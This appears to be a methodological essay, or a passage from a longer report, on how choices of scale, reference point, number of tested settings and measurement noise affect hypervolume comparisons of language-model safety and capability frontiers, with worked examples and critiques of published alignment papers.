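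On a log scale, an evaluator can avoid an infinite score for a violation rate of zero by treating any rate below some floor as equal to the floor. The choice of floor then determines much of the result. For a configuration with a capability lead of 0.20 over the reference point, reducing the violation rate from 48% to zero adds an area of 0.34 with a floor of 1%, 0.54 with a floor of 0.1% and 0.74 with a floor of 0.01%. On the raw scale it adds 0.096. If the evaluator sets the floor at one divided by the number of trials, a model with no violations gets a better score when it is tested on more trials.

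Models can also reach or approach the maximum score on capability tests. OpenAI reports scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. A more capable later model can't score higher on ExploitBench, and rescaling can't recover differences that the test didn't measure.

Unlike a curved scale, a cap gives every value above a certain limit the same score. Because it is not strictly increasing, it can change dominance as well as area. Suppose the safety test can't measure anything above 0.90 and the capability test can't measure anything above 0.76. Checkpoint 1's configurations become (0.90, 0.40), (0.80, 0.55) and (0.50, 0.76), while checkpoint 2's stay at (0.90, 0.50), (0.80, 0.65) and (0.60, 0.76). Checkpoint 2 now appears to dominate because the caps have removed the two advantages that made the pair incomparable, checkpoint 1's safety above 0.90 and its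 capability above 0.76.

### Reward-model scores

A reward model grades a language model's replies, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of replies. Its scores have no natural zero and no ceiling. Adding a constant to all the scores, or doubling them, doesn't change the hypervolume comparison if the reference point is changed in the same way.

Converting rewards into probabilities does matter. In many reward models, the difference between two rewards represents the log-odds that a person would prefer one reply to the other. Replies that score 0, 2 and 4 points above a fixed baseline reply would then win against it 50%, 88% and 98% of the time. The first 2-point increase raises the win rate by 38 percentage points, while the second raises it by only 10. An evaluator who reports win rates will therefore give less credit for improving replies that are already good.

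Replacing the reward model between checkpoints is riskier than changing the scale. The new scores may be a nonlinear function of the old ones, or may rank some replies differently. Either way, the evaluator has to regrade the older checkpoint's replies with the new reward model.

### Hours or log-hours

Task length has the widest range of any common capability scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve that predicts success from task length and finds where it crosses 50%. The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, but METR publishes the horizon in minutes or hours.

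METR published the latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of the figures, which is that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the longest horizon at the start of the year at about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. It also gives an estimate of about 12 hours for the next version, Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

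Raising the time horizon from 5 to 12 hours adds 7 hours, while raising it from 12 hours to a 40-hour working week adds 28, four times as much. Measured in doublings, the increases are 1.3 and 1.7. An evaluator who plots safety against time horizon has to decide whether the area should reflect hours or doublings.

In an invented example, two models have one configuration each. The cautious model has a safety of 0.95 and a horizon of 12 hours, and the permissive model has a safety of 0.60 and a horizon of 40 hours. The reference point is a safety of zero and a horizon of one hour.

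| Capability scale | Cautious model | Permissive model |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | 0.95 × 11 = 10.5 | 0.60 × 39 = 23.4 |
| Doublings from one hour | 0.95 × 3.58 = 3.41 | 0.60 × 5.32 = 3.19 |

The permissive model's area is more than twice as large as the cautious model's when the horizon is measured in hours, but the cautious model's is larger when it is measured in doublings. The base of the logarithm doesn't affect this result, because changing it is a linear rescaling. The result does depend on the reference horizon, the lowest one that counts, which can't be zero because zero has no logarithm. If the reference is two hours instead of one, the permissive model also has the larger area in doublings.

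The choice between hours and doublings matters more over a series of checkpoints. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. Suppose a model starts with a horizon of 40 hours and a safety of 0.90, and a year later its successor has ten times the horizon but a safety of 0.45. With the same reference point, the hypervolume grows to about five times its original size if the horizon is measured in hours, but falls by about 19% if it is measured in doublings.

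Log-hours aren't a neutral scale either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI systems was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and roughly proportional to the logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian's fitted curve could serve as a third capability scale, with its own hypervolumes.

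ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. If the error multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor, it rescales hours linearly and shifts log-hours by a constant, so it can't reverse a ranking as long as the reference point moves too. But if an evaluator fixes the reference at one hour, the ranking can reverse. In the invented example, dividing both horizons by 2.3 turns the cautious model's lead in doublings into a deficit, 2.26 against 2.47.

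The task set can also cap long horizons. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had, so two models above that level were hard to tell apart. The updated set includes much longer tasks. A cap on task length can also affect shorter horizons, because the curve is fitted to all the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping task lengths at 8 hours lowers 50% horizons by 10–15%.

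METR publishes its horizons for each model, not for each safety setting. One evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and at least a week or two, and measuring a whole frontier would mean repeating it at each setting. The examples above apply the geometry to METR's scale and are not measured frontiers.

### Weighted hypervolume

Instead of bending an axis, an evaluator can keep the raw scores and use the weighted hypervolume, which adds up a positive weight w over the dominated region:

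weighted HV = ∬ w(safety, capability) d(safety) d(capability).

Any smooth rescaling of the separate axes gives the same areas as some weighting of the raw plot. The logarithmic safety scale, for example, corresponds to a weight of 1/((1 − safety) × ln 10). This weight grows without limit as safety approaches 1, which is why a perfect score produces an infinite area. Auger and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring a finite total weight over any bounded region.

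Weights can also express preferences that rescaling each axis separately cannot, such as extra credit for capability only where safety is high, but someone has to choose the weights. In the running pair, with the reference point at (0.2, 0.2), suppose area above a safety of 0.80 counts k times as much as area below it. Checkpoint 1 has an area of 0.291 below that line and 0.036 above it, and checkpoint 2 has 0.314 and 0.030, so checkpoint 1 leads if k is greater than about 3.8. A stakeholder may be sure that high safety deserves extra weight but have no view on whether k should be 3 or 4, and that choice determines which checkpoint leads.

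*Investigating and Exploiting the Bias of the Weighted Hypervolume* (Auger, Bader and colleagues, 2009) describes a way to avoid specifying the weight directly. The user draws an imagined frontier and specifies how densely the chosen points should lie along each part of it. A formula then gives the weight that would produce that density when the number of points is large. Density grows with the square root of the weight, so doubling the density in one region takes four times the weight there. The formula covers only the frontier, and Auger and colleagues extend the weight to the rest of the plot in stripes that fan out from the ideal point. They designed the method to steer a search. An evaluator who used it to score finished checkpoints would still have to choose the imagined frontier, the density, the arrangement of the stripes and the reference point.

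Tu and colleagues use weighting to examine parts of the front separately. The standard hypervolume is an average over all directions from the reference point, and their generalised hypervolume gives some directions more weight than others. On one two-objective test problem, every search method found one part of the front quickly and most of the difficulty lay at the left-hand end, which the standard hypervolume did not show. Reporting several regions separately demands less of the evaluator than choosing one correct weighting, but someone still has to choose the regions.

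### Logarithmic hypervolume

The logarithmic hypervolume measures the area after taking the logarithm of every objective. *The logarithmic hypervolume indicator* (2011) addresses the problem that sets with the largest ordinary hypervolume can approximate a front poorly when the error is a ratio. As defined in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, a set has an approximation ratio of 1.25 if every point on the front is within a factor of 1.25 of some point in the set on both objectives, and no smaller factor works. The 2011 paper proves that maximising the logarithmic hypervolume gives a ratio close to the best possible, and supports this with experiments on benchmark functions. On straight fronts and one family of curved ones, however, maximising the ordinary hypervolume gives the best possible ratio if the set has to include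 both ends.

The logarithmic hypervolume needs a reference point above zero on every objective, and the evaluator must also choose which quantity to take the logarithm of. Taking the logarithm of safety scores, which are shares of requests refused, makes 0.98 and 0.999 almost the same, because their ratio is only 1.02. The corresponding violation rates are 2% and 0.1%, a ratio of 20, so they remain far apart on a logarithmic scale. With natural logarithms of the raw safety and capability scores and a reference point of (0.2, 0.2), checkpoint 2 leads by 1.914 to 1.909. Checkpoint 1 led in the opening example because the logarithm was taken of violations.

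## How do the number of tested settings and measurement error affect the hypervolume?

Testing more settings of a checkpoint can raise its hypervolume but never lower it, and random measurement error tends to raise it too. If an evaluator tests one checkpoint at more settings than another, or measures it less precisely, their hypervolumes can differ even when the checkpoints are equally good.

### More settings, more area

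A new setting adds a rectangle to the union and never takes one away. Suppose a model's full frontier is the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the reference point is the origin. The evaluator tests μ settings that divide the line into μ + 1 equal parts. Every strip then has a width of 1/(μ + 1), and the heights fall from μ/(μ + 1) to 1/(μ + 1) in equal steps, so

HV = (1 + 2 + … + μ)/(μ + 1)² = μ/(2(μ + 1)).

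Three settings give 0.375 and nine give 0.45, a gain of 20% for the same model. The area under the whole line is 0.5.

A gain of this size can hide a real difference between models. If a weaker model's frontier has the same shape as a stronger model's but every score is 8% lower, testing nine settings gives the weaker model a hypervolume of 0.92² × 0.45 = 0.381. This is higher than the 0.375 the stronger model gets from three settings, even though the stronger model's full frontier dominates. In the running example, a fourth configuration for checkpoint 2 at (0.93, 0.45) would add 0.03 × 0.45 = 0.0135 to its hypervolume. With the origin as the reference point, checkpoint 2 would then lead by 0.6495 to 0.647.

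A fair comparison should use the same number of settings for each checkpoint and the same rule for choosing them, such as adjusting each checkpoint until it reaches a fixed list of safety scores. The hypervolume depends on how the settings are spaced as well as how many there are. Three settings on the straight line with safety scores of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give a hypervolume of 0.1725, less than half of what three evenly spaced ones give. Evenly spaced values of a threshold or penalty can easily produce bunched points like these.

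Testing extra settings can't lower the hypervolume, even if the model performs poorly in them. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers looked the same as after training on correct advice alone, until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning switched off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the share grew. An evaluator who tested only with reasoning on would miss this. But adding settings with reasoning off might not change the hypervolume, because a configuration that others dominate adds no area, however unsafe it is.

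### Where the best settings lie

Auger and colleagues proved that, on a straight frontier, the μ settings with the largest hypervolume are evenly spaced. In the example above, the reference point is the frontier's nadir point, so settings at the two ends add no hypervolume and the best settings are all interior. Placing two of the settings at the ends would lower the hypervolume from 0.375 to 0.25 with three settings, and from 0.45 to 0.4375 with nine.

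On a curved frontier, a setting between two others adds the most hypervolume where the frontier's steepness equals the setting's capability lead over its safer neighbour divided by its safety lead over its less safe neighbour. As the number of settings grows, the density of the best settings along the safety axis becomes proportional to the square root of the steepness. For example, if capability equals 1 − safety², the frontier is four times as steep at a safety of 1.00 as at 0.25, so the best settings are twice as dense near 1.00, and half of them have a safety above 0.63.

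The positions of the best settings depend only on the frontier's slope, not on whether it bends inwards or outwards, although Zitzler and Thiele had suspected that the bend mattered. Changing the units of a score multiplies every slope by the same factor, so it doesn't move the best settings.

The same analysis gives the area that the staircase misses. With the best placement and many settings, it is approximately

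(∫ √|slope| d(safety))² / (2μ),

so doubling the number of settings halves the missing area. For the straight line this is 1/(2μ), close to the exact 1/(2(μ + 1)). Auger and colleagues say that they can't prove one step of the derivation completely rigorously, but numerical searches with 10, 100 and 1,000 points on a test problem moved towards the predicted density. For an evaluator with five settings it is a rough guide at best, and the slope is unknown until someone has tested the model.

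### Staircase or convex hull?

The staircase covers only requirements that a single tested configuration meets. A deployer can sometimes meet more by routing each request at random to one of two configurations. If both scores are averages over requests, the mixture's expected scores lie on the straight line between the two configurations. By varying the odds and the pair, the deployer can reach any point on the convex hull, the outline formed by a string stretched over the outermost configurations.

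For checkpoint 1, sending 62.5% of requests to the safest configuration and the rest to the most capable one gives (0.80, 0.5575). The middle configuration is worse, at (0.80, 0.55), so it adds area to the staircase but not to the hull. All three of checkpoint 2's configurations are on its hull.

| Reference point | Outline | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Staircase | 0.647 | 0.636 | Checkpoint 1 by 0.011 |
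| Origin | Convex hull | 0.703 | 0.655 | Checkpoint 1 by 0.048 |
| Nadir point | Staircase | 0.045 | 0.096 | Checkpoint 2 by 0.051 (113%) |
| Nadir point | Convex hull | 0.101 | 0.115 | Checkpoint 2 by 0.014 (14%) |

Checkpoint 1 gains more hypervolume from the hull because its configurations are further apart, which leaves larger gaps between its staircase and the hull. The linear rule for moving the reference point still holds, since the extreme configurations are the same. But the break-even line moves so far that checkpoint 1 has the larger hypervolume for about 90% of the reference points between the origin and the nadir point, up from 6% with the staircase.

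The hull also depends less on how many settings the evaluator tests. With μ evenly spaced interior settings on the straight frontier, the hull's area falls short of the true 0.5 by 1/(μ + 1)², so it is 0.4375 with three settings and 0.49 with nine. If the evaluator tests both ends of the line, the hull's area is exactly 0.5 without any other settings.

Random routing is also a useful baseline for more sophisticated systems. Overman and Bayati also tested their threshold router on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where it traded accuracy against cost. It was more accurate than a random router of equal cost at four of five risk limits, but about one percentage point less accurate at the loosest limit.

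The hull is the wrong outline when a score isn't an average over requests. For example, a persistent attacker needs an average of 50 attempts against checkpoint 1's safest configuration and 2 against its most capable one. If the deployer routes half of all requests to each, the attacker needs an average of only 1/0.26, or about 3.8, attempts rather than the midpoint of 26, because the attacker soon reaches the permissive configuration. A deployer may also be unwilling to treat users differently at random. In either case, the staircase better describes what the checkpoint offers.

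### Why noise makes a frontier look better

Suppose a checkpoint has two identical configurations, each with a true safety of 0.80 and capability of 0.60. The measured safety of each is independently 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, with equal probability. With the origin as the reference point, the true hypervolume is 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48, but the measured hypervolume depends on whichever configuration looks safer. In three cases out of four, at least one error is positive and the measured hypervolume is 0.51. In the fourth it is 0.45, so the average is 0.495.

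A single configuration would give an average hypervolume of 0.48, so the excess over that value comes from choosing between noisy scores. The excess grows with the number of configurations. The average is 0.506 with four identical configurations and approaches 0.51 with a very large number.

On any frontier, as one configuration's safety score rises, the area grows slowly or not at all while other configurations already cover most or all of the new strip. It grows faster once the configuration has overtaken them. An upward error therefore adds at least as much area as an equal downward error removes. So if the errors are independent and average zero, the expected hypervolume is at least as large as the true one. The two are equal when the configurations are too far apart for errors to change their order, so errors inflate the expected hypervolume more on a tightly bunched frontier than on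 a widely spaced one.

Using the same prompts for every setting helps. If the two identical configurations always had the same error because the same prompts were unusually easy for both, the average would again be 0.48.

Branke (2023), in *Performance Metrics for Multi-Objective Optimisation Algorithms Under Noise*, describes three mistakes that noise can cause. A good configuration may look dominated and drop off the frontier, a dominated one may look good and stay on it, and a user may choose the wrong configuration from a frontier that is otherwise correct. As Branke added more noise to one fixed set of solutions, the standard R2 score, where lower is better, improved from 12.7 to 7.1. When Branke instead let simulated users choose from the noisy scores and graded them on the true value of their choices, the result worsened from 13.0 to 13.4. Branke leaves a version of this test for hypervolume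 to future work.

*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) resampled selected solutions from a noisy frontier 100 times each. The repeated measurements formed a cloud around each solution, and the original frontier consisted of the best outliers from these clouds.

### Checking a frontier on new data

The obvious remedy is to choose configurations on one set of prompts and score them on another. In the example of two identical configurations, retesting the one that seemed better gives 0.48 on average.

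In *Mind the Gap*, Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) tried up to 500 random settings of two kinds of classifier, a random forest and a linear model, on a credit-scoring dataset, with precision and recall as the objectives. They picked each frontier on one part of the data and retested the whole frontier on another. Some of the chosen settings then dominated others, so they computed two hypervolumes. The optimistic one uses the best of the chosen settings on the new data, and the pessimistic one uses the worst, as if the user had ended up with those.

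| Settings tried | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, data used for choosing | 0.566 | 0.636 | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Random forest, new data (pessimistic to optimistic) | 0.565–0.583 | 0.597–0.613 | 0.606–0.627 | 0.572–0.638 |
| Linear model, data used for choosing | 0.580 | 0.594 | 0.633 | 0.634 |
| Linear model, new data (pessimistic to optimistic) | 0.597–0.599 | 0.563–0.580 | 0.586–0.599 | 0.564–0.592 |

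On the data used to choose settings, the hypervolume rises with every increase in the number of settings, as it must. On new data, both of the linear model's values fall between 200 and 500 settings. Feurer and colleagues call one classifier better only if its pessimistic value exceeds the other's optimistic value. By that rule, the linear model is better after 50 settings, the random forest is better after 200, and neither is better after 500. This is a small demonstration with one dataset and one split, but the mechanism is not specific to classifiers.

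Another remedy is to repeat the measurements. For simulated driving tests, *Handling Noise in Search-Based Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports both a "predicted" hypervolume from the noisy scores and an "effective" one from the average of 30 repeats of each solution. In the example, averaging each configuration's scores before building the frontier brings the hypervolume closer to 0.48 as repeats are added, while computing a hypervolume for each repeat and then averaging brings it closer to 0.495.

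If repeating the measurements is impractical, *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (2021) suggests fitting a statistical model to all the scores and using its smoothed predictions to decide which configurations are on the frontier. The accuracy of the result is then limited by how well the statistical model fits.

### Small samples in recent checkpoint evaluations

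Recent safety papers show that a checkpoint's scores can be based on very few tasks or training runs. *SafeBranch* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to control a simulated household robot and used the same 32 tasks to select checkpoints and report the main results, with no separate development set. The share of tasks completed safely rose from 0.031 to 0.281, or from one task to nine. The share completed at all fell from 0.656 to 0.594, or from 21 tasks to 19.

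Nine successes out of 32 give a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.45, before any allowance for selection. With a sample this small, choosing the best checkpoint could inflate the score considerably. If eight equally good checkpoints each had a true rate of 0.25 and independent errors, the best would score about 0.36 on average. Lee and colleagues applied the same procedure to every method, which makes the comparison between trained models fairer. But the untrained model has no checkpoints to choose from, so the gain over it is most exposed to this bias. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because safe completion also rose by 0.30 and 0.42 on two larger sets of altered tasks.

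In *SafeCap*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three different random seeds to train a model that answers questions about images, then compared the three runs after 100 training steps.

| Seed | Average safety | Average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 50.29 | 52.95 |
| 43 | 52.15 | 55.98 |
| 44 | 50.06 | 54.02 |
| Untrained model | 40.43 | 53.13 |

Seed 43 dominates the other two. If an evaluator treated the three runs as three settings of one checkpoint, the frontier would consist of seed 43 alone, with a hypervolume of 0.292 (scores as fractions, reference point at the origin). The average of the three runs' hypervolumes is 0.276, so pooling the seeds would inflate the result by nearly 6%. A developer who released the seed 43 model would keep some of that advantage, but not the part due to luck on these particular tests.

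With so few seeds, the type of interval also matters. Ma and colleagues used a t-test, which allows for the small number of runs, and estimated a safety gain of 10.4 points (95% interval 7.6 to 13.2). The 1.2-point change in utility was not statistically significant.

### An interval for the difference

Confirming a narrow lead can take many prompts. In the running example, suppose each safety and capability score is a pass rate on its own set of 500 prompts. Weighting each score's error by how much that score affects the hypervolume gives a standard error of about 0.020 for the difference in hypervolume, with the origin as the reference point. Checkpoint 1's lead of 0.011 then has a 95% interval from about −0.028 to 0.050. Reducing the margin of error to 0.011 would take about 6,300 prompts per score.

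Giving both checkpoints the same prompts reduces that number. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable at the usual 5% level if the analysis treats their results as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging many answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4.

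Wang found that, as a rule of thumb, pairing halves the variance of a difference. If this also held for differences in hypervolume, comparing the running pair would take about 3,100 prompts per score.

Wang also compared two training runs on 500 software tasks. The difference was 1.7 standard errors with pairing alone and 3.5 after also averaging over five consecutive checkpoints. Averaging helps compare training methods, but it doesn't help determine whether one of those five checkpoints is better than the next.

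The bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement, is a practical way to get an interval for a hypervolume difference. The steps for two checkpoints are as follows.

1. Draw prompts with replacement within each benchmark, and use the same draw for both checkpoints and all their settings.
2. For each prompt, draw from the model's repeated answers, and for each answer draw from the judge's repeated verdicts.
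3. Recompute every score, rebuild both frontiers, and measure both hypervolumes from the same fixed reference point.
4. Record the difference, repeat several thousand times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the question is about a training method rather than two particular checkpoints, the evaluator should also draw from several training seeds at the start of each round.

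Prompts that paraphrase one another have to be resampled together. Kaplan wrote six versions of each question in two of the three test sets and resampled whole questions, because answers to the six versions tend to agree. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) resamples prompts separately within each safety benchmark, so that prompts from a large benchmark can't displace those from a small one. For one benchmark, it also resamples separately within each of six attack methods. It uses 10,000 resamples for some results because the intervals changed with the random seed when it used 2,000.

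In Kaplan's data, most of the noise came from the model rather than the AI judge, so resampling answers reduces noise more than resampling verdicts. Resampling verdicts also doesn't reveal a judge's consistent errors. These errors cancel in a comparison if they affect both checkpoints equally, which is a good reason to keep the same judge between releases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends resampling answers, but advises against changing the sampling temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, just to reduce noise. When measuring a frontier, changing the temperature would also mean testing a different configuration.

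*Functional compatibility as a determinant of persistent neural learning* (2026) gives a paired bootstrap interval for a hypervolume difference between learning methods, calculated by resampling the differences from five seeds. Later analyses use all 5⁵ = 3,125 possible resamples. The paper doesn't adjust the intervals for choosing the strongest competitor after seeing the results. Such an interval also can't extend beyond the smallest and largest of the seed differences, so it is likely to be too narrow when there are only a few seeds.

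Resampling adds to the upward bias from noise. In the example of two identical configurations, the true hypervolume is 0.48 and the measured one averages 0.495. Adding a second round of the same errors to the measured scores, as a bootstrap roughly does, raises the average to 0.5025. The evaluator can use this second increase as an estimate of the bias and subtract it, but here that would correct only half of the error.

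Selecting the best result can even put a reported value outside its own bootstrap interval. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) measures how clearly a model's internal activations separate 16 pairs of contrasting prompts, using whichever direction separates those pairs best. The result for one small Llama model was 8.37, above its bootstrap interval of 3.64 to 7.95.

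If two checkpoints have the same number of settings, similar spacing and equally precise scores, much of the bias cancels in the difference between their hypervolumes. Kaplan's null test can measure the remaining noise. Applying it to hypervolumes would mean running the whole evaluation twice on one unchanged checkpoint and comparing the two results. Repeating this would show how large a difference noise alone can produce.

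### How often each region is reached

Unlike an interval for the hypervolume, the attainment function shows which part of the frontier is uncertain. For each pair of minimum safety and utility scores, it gives the probability that a run produces at least one configuration that meets both. An evaluator estimates this probability as the fraction of runs that do. All three runs by Ma and colleagues meet a requirement of 0.50 safety and 0.52 utility, two meet 0.50 and 0.54, and one meets 0.51 and 0.55. The untrained model meets none of these requirements.

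*The Relationship Between the Covered Fraction, Completeness and Hypervolume Indicators* (Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca, 2011) shows that the expected hypervolume is the integral of the attainment function over the region bounded by the reference point. In the example of two identical configurations, for capability requirements up to 0.60, the probability that at least one configuration appears to meet both requirements is 1 for safety requirements up to 0.75, 0.75 for those above 0.75 and up to 0.85, and 0 for higher ones. The integral is 0.60 × (0.75 + 0.10 × 0.75) = 0.495, the same biased average as before. The attainment function therefore shows where the measured results vary, but it has the same upward bias as the scores used to calculate it.

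Watanabe provides software that draws the outline that a given share of runs reaches, such as a quarter, half or three quarters. The outline for half the runs is the counterpart of a median. Drawing it for both checkpoints, with a band between the quarter and three-quarter outlines, would show whether checkpoint 2's advantage in the middle of the range is more consistent across runs than checkpoint 1's at the ends. With three runs, the only possible shares are one third, two thirds and all, so the band needs more runs than most safety papers report.

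The basic attainment function gives the probability of meeting each requirement separately. If half of the runs reach a very safe configuration and half reach a very capable one, it doesn't show whether these are the same runs. Grunert da Fonseca and Fonseca describe higher-order versions that give the probability of meeting two or more requirements in the same run, but they know of no practical use of the versions for three or more, because they are too hard to compute.

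## What do published hypervolume results on language-model safety allow a reader to conclude?

Published hypervolumes rarely let a reader do more than rank the methods within one table, for that table's settings and reference point. Three recent papers test overlapping sets of methods on the same safety task. None states its reference point, and one ranks three methods in the opposite order to the other two papers. A fourth paper measures a volume over accuracy, safety and cost. All four compare ways of steering a model or wrapping code around it, not successive releases of one model.

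### One safety task in three papers

*PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used a task that *UniARM* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) and *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) later repeated with changes. The prompts come from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K, a dataset designed to provoke harmful answers. Alpaca-7B, a small older model, generates the replies. One reward model scores them for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The user sets two weights that add up to 1. Each pair of weights gives one configuration, whose scores are averages over the test prompts.

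The methods differ in how they use the weights. Rewarded Soups fine-tunes one copy of the model for each objective and averages their parameters. MOD also fine-tunes two copies but combines their predictions for the next token. GenARM leaves the base model unchanged and trains a separate reward model for each objective, which grades every possible next token. The chance of a token is then

P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × P_help(token)^(α/β) × P_harmless(token)^((1 − α)/β),

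where α is the weight on helpfulness and β sets how strongly the reward models steer. PARM replaces the two reward models with one that takes the weights as an input, and UniARM is a variant of PARM in which the objectives share more parameters.

Chen and colleagues' method, CAGE, treats the objectives as players in a game. Each objective offers the model an incentive for every candidate token, between zero and the token's weighted reward. The larger a token's total incentive, the more likely the model is to choose it. An objective's payoff rises when the model chooses tokens it favours but falls by whatever it offers, so its best offer is no larger than necessary. The algorithm adjusts the offers until they converge.

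The table gives the hypervolumes with Alpaca-7B as the base model.

| | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 69.79 | 68.54 | n/a |
| MOD | 89.96 | 88.73 | 114.05 |
| GenARM | 99.34 | 97.68 | 110.66 |
| PARM | 113.38 | 108.95 | 102.64 |
| UniARM | n/a | 129.16 | n/a |
| CAGE | n/a | n/a | 261.26 |
| Weight settings | 11 | 11 | 8 |
| Test prompts | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
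| Longest reply (tokens) | 1,024 | 512 | 512 |

Each paper reports the highest total for its own method, and the three winning totals are 113, 129 and 261. The last two (129.16 and 261.26) may not be on the same scale, because Chen and colleagues describe UniARM without testing it, and their totals for the older methods don't match the earlier ones. A trend line through the three totals would therefore show a sudden acceleration in progress that may not have happened.

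Even without knowing the reference point, a reader can conclude that a set with a larger hypervolume is not dominated by the other. GenARM's frontier therefore did not dominate PARM's in the runs by Lin and colleagues, and PARM's did not dominate GenARM's in the runs by Chen and colleagues. These conclusions are compatible. If both groups had measured the same pair of frontiers, neither would dominate the other.

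### What the totals reveal about the missing reference point

All three papers define the hypervolume relative to a reference point z but never report its value. Their definition is for objectives to be minimized, with z above the measured points. Higher reward scores are better, so the researchers presumably reversed the signs before calculating the hypervolume.

The totals still limit where z can be. Xie and colleagues report a hypervolume of 68.54 for Rewarded Soups. A single configuration 8.3 points above z on both scores would contribute a rectangle of 68.9, which exceeds that total. Every Rewarded Soups configuration must therefore be less than 8.3 points above z on at least one of the two scores. That is fairly close for these reward models, whose harmlessness scores for individual replies in the same paper range from −44.25 to 19.00.

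UniARM's hypervolume is 18.5% higher than PARM's, but that percentage depends on the reference point, so it doesn't measure how much safer or more helpful the replies became.

The first two papers probably used the same reference point, or nearly the same one. Xie and colleagues reran the older methods with half the reply length, and their four totals are only 1.4% to 3.9% below the originals. PARM's lead over GenARM was 14.1% in the first paper and 11.5% in the second. Agreement between two groups is decent evidence that the lead is real for this task and this measure, although neither table gives an uncertainty interval.

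### Why the third paper disagrees

In Chen and colleagues' results, MOD's hypervolume is 27% higher than in the first paper and GenARM's is 11% higher, while PARM's is 9% lower. A different reference point or different scores could explain these differences, and a second measure in the same papers helps distinguish between the two explanations.

The mean inner product multiplies each average score by the weight the user put on it, adds the results, and averages over all the settings. A method scores well if it is helpful when the user asks for helpfulness. The calculation doesn't use a reference point.

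| Mean inner product | Lin and colleagues | Xie and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 2.15 | 2.36 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 0.80 | 1.78 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 2.59 | 2.75 | 0.502 |

PARM falls from first place to last on this measure too, so the reference point can't fully explain the drop. Different units can't fully explain it either, because multiplying every reward by the same number wouldn't change the order. Reply length is also an unlikely cause, since the second and third papers both capped replies at 512 tokens.

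The groups trained the older methods differently. Lin and colleagues used rank-8 adapters for both MOD and GenARM (a higher rank means more trainable parameters). Chen and colleagues used rank 64 for MOD, following its original paper, and rank 4 for GenARM. They say they reproduced all three older methods from the official code, but the same code can produce a different frontier with other training choices.

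They also tested different weights. The first two groups varied the weight on helpfulness from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Chen and colleagues' main comparison runs from 0.1 to 0.8, which leaves out both ends. CAGE takes about 18.6 hours on one GPU for each setting, so testing more settings would take a lot of computing time.

Chen and colleagues' sensitivity tests suggest that the choice of weights matters a lot. They spaced the weights 0.2 apart in these tests, which gives six settings if both ends are included. CAGE considers only the N most likely next tokens, and the main results use N = 50. CAGE+ is a version of CAGE with a single reward model, as in PARM.

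| | N = 20, weights 0.2 apart | N = 50, weights from 0.1 to 0.8 | N = 100, weights 0.2 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 329.37 | 261.26 | 327.94 |
| CAGE+ | 271.71 | 176.60 | 254.82 |

The dip at 50 candidate tokens probably comes from the list of weights, because 50 is unlikely to be much worse than both 20 and 100. The other possibility is that the researchers also moved the reference point between tables. If only the weights changed, six widely spread settings give a hypervolume about 26% larger than eight settings that leave out the ends of the range, and for CAGE+ the difference is 44% to 54%. Those differences are larger than UniARM's 18.5% gain over PARM.

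Chen and colleagues conclude from these tests that their method is robust to the choice of N, and the totals for N = 20 and N = 100 support that. But neither total can be meaningfully compared with the 261.26 in the main table or with the older methods' totals beside it.

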